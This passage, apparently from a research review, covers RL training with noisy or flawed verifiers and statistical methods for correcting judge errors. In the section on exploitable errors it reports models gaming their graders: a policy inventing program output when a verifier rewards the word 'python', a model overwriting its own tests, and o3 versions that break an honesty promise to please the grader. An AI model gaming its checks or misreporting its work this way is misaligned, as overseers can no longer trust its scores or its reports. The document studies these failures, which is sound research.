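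Training was less tolerant of reward errors on open-ended questions, where Lv and colleagues used reward models of differing accuracy. A policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model won comparisons by a net 4% against one trained with a 75% accurate model, and by about 25% against one trained with a 65% accurate model. The least accurate reward model's scores also varied much less, which may explain part of the larger gap.

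Studies disagree on whether flipping the rewards of individual answers does more harm than flipping every reward for a question. Lv and colleagues flipped every reward for a chosen question, and they expected flips on individual answers to do little more than slow training. Gupta and Joshi report the opposite from another study, in which flipping 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2. The training method may explain the difference. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a group of eight wrong answers has no effect on training, even if all eight rewards are flipped. Flipping only one reward gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65. Lv and colleagues used PPO, an older method that doesn't make this comparison.

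### When a delay becomes a loss

According to the simple theory, random errors only slow training. At J = 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. But real runs usually have a fixed budget, and in the Python experiment every noisy run ended with lower accuracy than the clean one.

With a KL penalty, longer training can't recover all the accuracy lost to random errors. If the penalty has weight β, training settles where the odds of a correct answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(1/β). Random errors reduce the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, so the multiplier shrinks to e^(J/β). If the reference model is right 30% of the time and β is 0.5, training settles at 76% accuracy with a perfect verifier, 63% at J = 0.7 and 44% at J = 0.3. With β at 0.1, accuracy exceeds 99% with a perfect verifier and at J = 0.7, and is 90% at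 J = 0.3. A small β therefore recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it also does less to limit exploits. Rad and colleagues prove that their version of the dynamics settles at a similar point, but their experiments didn't test this because they used no KL penalty.

Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, in the experiments of *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Those runs used a fixed budget and a KL penalty but left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move an output's probability. Restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points in a short test, so the setup may account for some of the damage.

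### Exploitable errors: plateau and collapse

To study systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues had models add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could check every answer perfectly. They made the verifier err by a fixed rule and recorded true accuracy throughout. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps of 256 answers each, using DAPO, a close relative of GRPO.

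| Error added to the verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
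| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed training, though OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of the run with many false negatives. Rejecting a common format did almost no harm, because the policies switched to another. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that the language detector misclassified.

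The systematic false positives were far more damaging. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then passed, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stopped. Accuracy stayed level because answers that are nearly right still require most of the arithmetic. Rewarding the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau. Qwen started with the word and then worked through the problem, usually correctly. But the 64.3% it reached is modest, since the untrained model scored 53.3% when the researchers only made its sampling less random.

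The word "python" led the model to write a short program and make up its output instead of calculating. In one example it reported −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct value is 79.637. Training rewarded this behaviour every time, and the model stopped doing arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They take all the outputs that contain a trigger t, compute the advantage each would have received from a perfect verifier, and average:

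$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

S_t is the set of outputs with the trigger, and A* is the advantage under the perfect verifier. C is positive if the trigger tends to appear in better answers and negative if it tends to appear in worse ones. The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. These four examples show the pattern.

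| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

An exploitable phrase that tends to appear in good answers spreads with them and causes a plateau, even if it is rare at first. A phrase that tends to appear in bad answers is harmless if it is rare, because the policy learns to solve the problem before it learns the exploit. If the phrase is common, the policy learns the exploit first. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions and never answering.

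A developer who suspects a particular trigger can measure both quantities before training, using the untrained model's outputs. The initial false positive rate is a poor substitute for these measurements. When Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, the initial rate fell but final accuracy fell too, probably because the policy learned to over- or underestimate. The starting model also matters. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python", so the exploit that ruined the base models did not affect it.

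How reliably an exploit works also matters. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit it. This may be because right answers always passed in these experiments, so an exploit that sometimes fails earns less reward on average, and models should use it less once right answers are common. An exploit that never fails earns as much as a right answer, so the outcome depends on which spreads faster, and a trigger word has the advantage of being the same for every question.

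Replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one on every tenth step was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the false positive rate still rose to 100%. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted every answer and nearly all the learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

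These errors were invented and the task was simple, but the pattern was the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Gupta and Joshi found similar outcomes with real verifiers. One judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock opening, and when a policy was trained against it, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. A policy that can overwrite its own tests may try to do so, fail, give up and later succeed. One such model cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

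Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit do less harm. Gupta and Joshi describe incomplete tests for short Python tasks that inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys did more harm when they came from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

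### The dispute over spurious rewards

A reward that ignores the answer has J = 0, so a model should learn nothing from it on average. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

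Clipping, which limits how much one update can change a word's probability, may explain why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math's answers. Random rewards push an output's probability up as often as down, but clipping does not limit the increases and decreases equally. If the limit is a 20% rise per update, a word with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%, while a word with a probability of 90% can never reach it, because it would need a probability of 108%. Training would then favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, and doing so more consistently may have improved its answers.

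The second is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems that could not have been in its training data.

The third is the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains in models other than Qwen. A model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so random rewards do little damage and the model is more likely to improve.

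Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, present evidence that none of these explanations is complete. They found gains on newly generated problems, which contamination can't explain. They also took two versions of OLMo-2, one from just before the final, curated stage of pretraining and one from just after it began, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Because the answers were identical, their quality can't explain the difference. They conclude that random updates can bring out an ability that the model already has but rarely uses.

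The prompt mattered too. When the researchers replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. These figures should be read cautiously because they come from the best runs. In the experiment with stored answers, one run of the later model rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. Updates that average to zero still move each run by chance, so a wide spread with a few large gains is partly to be expected.

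Although the mechanism is still unsettled, a rising score on an old benchmark does not show that the reward was informative, especially with a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues also relied on Qwen and MATH-500. However, their run with 50% of the rewards flipped did not improve, so at least some of the gain with 40% flipped probably came from the signal that remained.

### Training that teaches a model to follow its grader

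A policy might learn to work out what its grader (the program or model that scores it) rewards and do that, which would let it exploit almost any flaw in the grader, whereas a trigger word exploits only one. Developers can't detect this from training scores, because when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks a high score acts exactly like one that does what its developers want.

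Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model is a reward-seeker by changing what it believes. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other set the preferences are swapped. To the extent that the copies' behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is a reward-seeker. As a check, they applied the method to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target each time on short Python tasks.

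They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more and more over the run, while its preferences between the other parties changed little. In one test, the model had to choose between completing a task and keeping an explicit promise of honesty. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

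Rewarding outright cheating had a stronger effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a copy that had learned to cheat on tests. An exploitable false positive may therefore make the model attend more closely to whatever scores it, as well as spreading one trick.

It isn't clear how general this is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

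Some researchers are trying to predict which traits training will spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In this equation, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. This is another form of the covariance from the start of the section, and it applies to any trait of an output, whether or not the verifier checks it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a framework that measures the separate training pressures behind such changes. A toy model in the forum post *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training covers a greater variety of tasks, even if it is very rare at first.

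## Correcting a signal whose error rates are known

An audit estimates how often a verifier passes wrong outputs and how often it fails correct ones. If those rates still hold, we can use them to calculate the true share of correct outputs from the verdicts, without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The same algebra can correct individual rewards during training, but it helps less there than the formulas predict.

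### Correcting a total

The earlier formula for the average observed reward also gives the pass rate. If a share c of the outputs is correct, then

$$\text{pass rate} = \text{false positive rate} + J \times c$$

and solving for c gives

$$c = \frac{\text{pass rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{J}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, it gives (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.30, the true share.

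The correction is small in this example but can be much larger. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the raw pass rate is too high when the true share is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, which is 33% in the example. If the coding model improved until 90% of its programs were correct, the tests would pass only 73% of them. The pass rate would understate the improvement, rising by 42 percentage points while the true share rose by 60.

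The formula needs the error rates for the outputs it is correcting. Once the policy has learned the default-value trick, 59% of its programs pass the tests. With the rates from the first audit, the formula gives (0.59 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.70, but the true share of correct programs is still 0.30. This estimate is further from the truth than the uncorrected pass rate, and the error is easy to miss because 70% is a plausible figure. With the new false positive rate of 50%, the formula gives the correct share, (0.59 − 0.50) / 0.30 = 0.30.

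### Adding a few labels to many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from a small labelled sample and uses the verifier's verdicts to adjust for the luck of the draw. The version called PPI++ computes

$$\text{estimate} = \text{share correct in the sample} + \lambda \, (\text{pass rate elsewhere} - \text{pass rate in the sample})$$

Suppose people label 100 extra programs from the same policy and find 34 correct. Thirty-six of these 100 pass the tests, compared with 31% of the other 1,000, so the sample probably contains more correct programs than usual. With λ at 0.62, the estimated share of correct programs is 0.34 + 0.62 × (0.31 − 0.36), or about 0.31.

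The best λ for m labelled and n unlabelled outputs is

$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m} \cdot \frac{c(1-c)\,J}{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the pass rate. As J approaches zero, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on the labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J instead, so a poor verifier makes it erratic. With 100 labels and 1,000 verdicts in the running example, the 95% margins of error are as follows.

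| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Counting the correct programs among the 100 labels | ±9.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the same labels | ±10.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.7 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the tests, because about 70 wrong programs and 30 correct ones are too few to estimate the two error rates precisely.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for pass/fail labels no other method is more precise than well-tuned PPI++ in large samples. They also compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 contests for each of three pairs of models. They treated a tenth of the votes as labels. J for the two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76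 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. Intervals from the raw verdicts were narrower, but for some pairs they missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

However, PPI++ needs a random sample of the outputs it is estimating. If the 100 labels came from a balanced audit set, with 50 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, PPI++ would estimate the true share of correct programs at about 41%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 30%, because it takes only the two error rates from the audit, which don't depend on the mix. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the labelled data had a different share of correct answers from the test data. PPI++ is the better choice when people can label a random sample of the current outputs, and Rogan–Gladen is better when the labels come from a different mix but the error rates still hold.

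### How many labels a judge can save

In the running example, PPI++ makes 100 labels as informative as about 178. Unlimited verdicts would raise that only to 193, because the fraction of labels that PPI++ saves can't exceed the squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth, which is 0.48 here.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This is because a judge can be accurate without being informative. When a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that always answers "correct" is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information. The most useful judge with that accuracy and a positive J makes only false negatives. Its squared correlation with the truth is 1 − 1/(2 × 0.9), or 0.44,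 so a developer who needed 1,000 labels would still need about 556. As the model's accuracy approaches 100%, the reduction approaches half. The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge.

Rogan–Gladen needs a better judge before it saves any labels. The condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that, if the two error rates are equal, J must exceed 0.71 for Rogan–Gladen to beat counting the same labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between models.

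### Why a small J makes corrections unstable

The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-c)^2 f(1-f)}{m_{\text{wrong}}} + \frac{c^2 g(1-g)}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right]$$

where f is the false positive rate, g the false negative rate, and the two m's count the labelled outputs of each kind. The first term is the chance variation in the pass rate, and the others come from the audit. The division by J² means that halving J roughly quadruples the variance. With 550 labels and 1,000 verdicts, the margin of error in the running example is 6 points before the policy learns the trick and 17 points afterwards, when J is 0.3.

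A small audit can produce impossible results. In Ravikumar (2026), *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, four language models recommended films, toys and local businesses, and a judge decided whether each title existed in the relevant catalogue. By the judge's count, between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's recommended films were missing from the catalogue. After a Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four shares were negative.

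Ravikumar blames the small number of labels, since only three of the hand-labelled films were truly missing from the catalogue. The judge caught all three, but a judge that misses 63% of such titles would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The corrected values went negative because the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 labelled films that were in the catalogue. This made its estimated false-alarm rate 2.5%, so the correction subtracted 2.5 points from every share. If the judge had accepted that film, the correction would have changed nothing. For toys, where 41 of the 78 labelled titles were missing, the correction moved the range from 49–61% to a believable 44–65%.

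### Sharing one calibration between two models

Comparing two models properly requires error rates for the judge on each model's answers, which doubles the labelling. A shortcut is to estimate the rates on one model (calibration) and reuse them for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. The judge, Mistral Large, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without their final answers and decided whether it led to the right choice. Calibration used a third of the questions, and the shared calibration, whose rates were applied to both models, used only Qwen's answers. Gemma was more accurate than Qwen on the biology questions.

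| Method | Gemma's lead in biology (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, as many labels as the shared calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

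The judge wrongly rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, so J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. That difference put the wrong model ahead in the raw verdicts, and the shared calibration then made the error larger. When both models get the same false positive rate, it cancels out of the comparison, and the corrected lead is the raw lead divided by J. Because J is positive, the division can't correct a wrong sign, and the lead goes from −12.7 to −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33.

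Separate calibrations removed most of the bias, but with J at 0.09 the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the correct winner but overestimated its lead, and neither of its intervals contained the true value.

Fiedler also derives how far a borrowed calibration shifts the estimate for a single model:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{c \times \Delta J + \Delta(\text{false positive rate})}{J_{\text{borrowed}}}$$

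Each Δ is the true value for the model minus the borrowed one. The formula also covers the outdated audit in the running example, where the error rates used for the later policy are borrowed from the earlier one. J has fallen by 0.4 and the false positive rate has risen by 0.4, so the shift is (0.3 × −0.4 + 0.4) / 0.7 = 0.40, which is the gap between 30% and 70%.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, with intervals. A clearly nonzero difference is a strong reason not to share a calibration, but an interval that includes zero doesn't make sharing safe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02, and the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

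Raw comparisons can also be right by luck. In law, the judge overrated both models by similar amounts, so the raw gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6.

### Correcting individual rewards

Cai and colleagues describe two ways to apply the error rates to each reward during training. The backward correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to a single verdict:

$$\text{corrected reward} = \frac{\text{observed reward} - \text{false positive rate}}{J}$$

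In the running example, a pass becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. Neither value is a possible true reward, but their average over many verdicts approaches the average true reward.

The forward correction sets the weight of each output in the update and leaves the reward unchanged. A pass gets a weight equal to the false negative rate, here 0.2, and a fail gets that rate minus one, here −0.8. It doesn't need the false positive rate, which makes it convenient for rule-based maths checkers, whose errors are mostly false negatives.

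| | Passes | Average raw reward | Average after backward correction | Average forward weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Wrong program | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 |
| Gap | | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Only the gap matters for the average update. The backward correction restores the gap to its full value of 1, while the forward correction leaves it at 0.7, the same as with the raw reward. Neither the random errors nor the corrections change the direction of the average update.

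The backward correction also becomes noisier as J shrinks. If the false positive rate is 50% and the false negative rate is 40%, J is 0.1, and the corrected rewards are +5 for a pass and −5 for a fail. The corrected rewards still average 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, but many outputs are needed to detect that difference of 1 when individual rewards can differ by 10.

### Why group normalisation cancels the correction

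The backward correction shifts and rescales the raw reward, and the forward weight is the raw reward minus a constant. GRPO removes these shifts and rescalings when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three programs out of ten pass, the backward-corrected rewards have a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.65. Each pass gets an advantage of (1.29 − 0.29) / 0.65 = 1.53, the same as without the correction.

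Cai and colleagues therefore replace GRPO's usual advantage with the corrected values and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* still divides by a standard deviation, but estimates what it would be with a perfect verifier by subtracting the variance that the errors add. In the running example, it divides by 0.46 instead of 0.66, which raises the average gap in advantage from 1.51 to 2.18, the same as with a perfect verifier. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so the backward correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J.

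A correction that survives normalisation changes three things, and a developer could also change them directly:

- The step size grows by 1/J, or 43% in the example. A higher learning rate has the same effect, and widely used optimisers such as AdamW largely undo any uniform change in the size of the gradient.
- The KL penalty counts for less relative to the reward. With J at 0.7, the correction has the same effect on this balance as reducing β from 0.5 to 0.35. In the earlier example with a β of 0.5, it would raise the accuracy at which training settles from 63% back to 76%.
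- The baseline changes under the forward correction. GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures, whereas the forward correction gives each failure a weight of −0.8. These pushes cancel on average, but they still affect individual updates, especially when clipping limits some of them.

### Results with injected errors

*Noise-corrected GRPO* reports runs with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark. The researchers flipped correct rewards at random and used the exact error rates in the correction. Accuracy improved in all 16 comparisons, six of which are shown here.

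| Model and benchmark | False positive / false negative rate | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10% / 20% | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
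| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

With mild errors, the corrected Llama model did better than the one trained on clean rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also helps the model generalise by acting as regularisation. But under Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies the advantages by 1/J, which can't add information. More likely, the original settings gave the reward too little weight for this model, in which case a smaller KL penalty might have helped just as much.

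Cai and colleagues injected errors at the running example's rates of 10% and 20%, and both corrections brought maths accuracy close to that of clean training. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, Llama-3.2-3B scored 60.7% before training, 50.0% after uncorrected training, and about 61% with either correction. Random errors with J at 0.7 should slow learning, not erase knowledge, so the uncorrected run was probably unstable for some other reason.

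They then made the false negatives systematic, so that the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% with the uncorrected reward, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. However, the false positive rate was 20% for every format, so switching formats could not make the policy's wrong answers more likely to be accepted.

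Wrong estimates of the error rates did little harm to the forward correction. The backward correction lost accuracy when the estimates were too high, because overestimates make the estimated J too small and the corrected rewards too large.

### Results with real verifiers

In the test with real errors, Cai and colleagues used a rule-based maths checker and the second-checker appeals described in the section on audits. The appeals restored rewards that the checker had wrongly withheld and provided the false negative rate for the forward correction. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks.

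| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |

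The full method beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. On a second measure, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, it did slightly worse than the plain checker for two of the four models. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from knowing the false negative rate, because the corrected runs also dropped GRPO's group average and its division by the standard deviation, and the comparison doesn't include a run with only those changes.

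*Noise-corrected GRPO* tested the correction with real reward models, converting their scores to pass or fail. With Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2%, was for Llama-3.2-1B trained with the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, whose errors are mostly false negatives. On programming tasks, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the two models tested gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

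One comparison in the same paper shows how much these results can vary by chance. With ordinary GRPO, correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation should leave training unchanged, because the correction cancels out. Yet Qwen3-0.6B scored 72.8% with this correction and 76.5% without it, a difference of 3.7 points. The full method scored 79.1%, which is a smaller difference from no correction, at 2.6 points.

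### Errors that follow the model's own mistakes

Both corrections apply the same error rates to every output. In the running example, before the policy learns the trick, the backward correction gives correct programs an average reward of 1, programs with the trick 1.29, and other wrong programs −0.14. The average over all wrong programs is zero, as the formula implies, but programs with the trick still earn more than correct ones. Cai and colleagues show that when errors depend on the output, a covariance term remains after the correction. They recommend strengthening the verifier as well, or estimating error rates that vary with the output.

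Wrong answer keys can cause the same problem. Suppose the right answer to a question is 13, and the model answers 13 half the time and 12 the other half. If the key lists an unrelated number such as 847, the verifier rejects every attempt and the question gives GRPO no training signal. But if the key lists 12, perhaps because a similar model wrote it, the verifier rewards every 12 and rejects every 13, so J is −1 for that question.

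If one key in ten is wrong in this way and the model is right half the time on every question, both error rates are 10% and the overall J is 0.8. The backward correction then gives the wrong answer 12 a reward of 1.13 and the right answer 13 a reward of −0.13, which increases the advantage the wrong answer already had. This helps explain why answer keys filled with the model's own mistakes did so much damage in the experiments described earlier.

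Whether an audit can find such errors depends on how it obtains its wrong answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated false positive rates by changing numbers in correct solutions or adding bugs to working programs, which mostly produces answers like 847. Finding cases like 12 requires trusted labels on the policy's own mistakes.

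## Smoothing repeated readings and allowing for selection

When J is small, a single corrected reward is too noisy to be a good guide to one output, but more readings help. A developer can score the same output several times, or follow a quantity such as the pass rate over many training steps. Averages, moving averages and Kalman filters differ in how far each new reading moves the current estimate. Picking the highest of many noisy scores adds a separate error, even if every score is unbiased.

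### How far a new reading should move the estimate

All three methods follow the same rule:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K \, (\text{reading} - \text{old estimate})$$

K is the gain, a number between 0 and 1. In a plain average, the nth reading has a gain of 1/n, so the tenth reading moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward that reading. An exponential moving average keeps K fixed, so old readings gradually lose their influence. Cai and colleagues used a fixed gain of 0.1 for their running estimate of the false negative rate.

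A Kalman filter calculates K from the uncertainty on each side. Suppose the old estimate has error variance P, the reading has noise variance R, and the two errors are independent. The new estimate's variance is then

$$(1-K)^2 P + K^2 R$$

This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − K)P + 2KR, equals zero, which gives

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \text{new variance} = (1-K)\,P$$

If an output's estimated quality is 0.50 with variance 0.04, and a judge then scores it 0.90 with noise variance 0.12, the gain is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 0.25. The new estimate is 0.50 + 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.60, and its variance is (1 − 0.25) × 0.04 = 0.03. *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering* (2017) explains that each source gets a weight inversely proportional to its variance, and that adding readings one at a time is as accurate as combining them all at once.

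In this example the old estimate was worth three readings (0.12 / 0.04), so the new reading counted as the fourth. If the output's quality is fixed, the next gains are 1/5 and 1/6, and the filter computes a plain average that counts the old estimate as three readings. If the quantity being estimated drifts, the filter adds a drift variance Q to P before each update. With Q at 0.01, the variance rises from 0.03 back to 0.04 each time, so the gain stays at 0.25 and the filter becomes an exponential moving average.

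A lower gain removes more noise but makes the estimate lag further behind a changing quantity. With a gain K of 0.25, a moving average is as steady as a plain average of seven readings and trails a quantity rising at a constant rate by three steps. With K at 0.1, it is as steady as a plain average of 19 readings and trails by nine steps. Suppose the test suite's false positive rate jumps from 10% to 50% because the policy has learned the default-value trick. Ten steps later, a moving average with K at 0.1 would have reached only 36%, and a plain average that already contained 100 readings would be at 14%.

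Bias passes through all of these filters unchanged. With the judge that adds 1.5 points to long essays, every filter converges on 7.5 for an essay that deserves 6. The calculated variance meanwhile shrinks towards zero, so the wrong answer looks more and more certain. (Engineers sometimes use a variant, the Schmidt–Kalman filter, that includes the likely size of a sensor's bias in the variance without trying to estimate the bias itself.)

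### Choosing between a critic and a batch average

A similar choice arises whenever training software computes an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward from the text written so far, and subtracts that prediction. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the critic's prediction and the average as two noisy estimates of the reward the policy would get on average from that point on.

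Let P_A be the variance of the critic's error. The batch average is the same number at every point, so its error variance, P_B, is the amount by which the true values differ from point to point. The best mixture gives the batch average a weight of P_A / (P_A + P_B), which is the Kalman gain. Nobody can compute this weight directly, because the true values are unknown. A quantity called explained variance does show which of the two errors is larger:

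$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\text{reward} - \text{prediction})}{\text{Var}(\text{reward})} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}$$

Here R is the variance from chance in the rest of the output. The second form follows because the reward has variance P_B + R, and subtracting the critic's prediction leaves variance P_A + R. If P_B is 0.06, R is 0.14 and P_A is 0.02, explained variance is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2, and the critic is the better baseline. If P_A is 0.10 instead, explained variance is −0.2, and the critic adds more noise than it removes.

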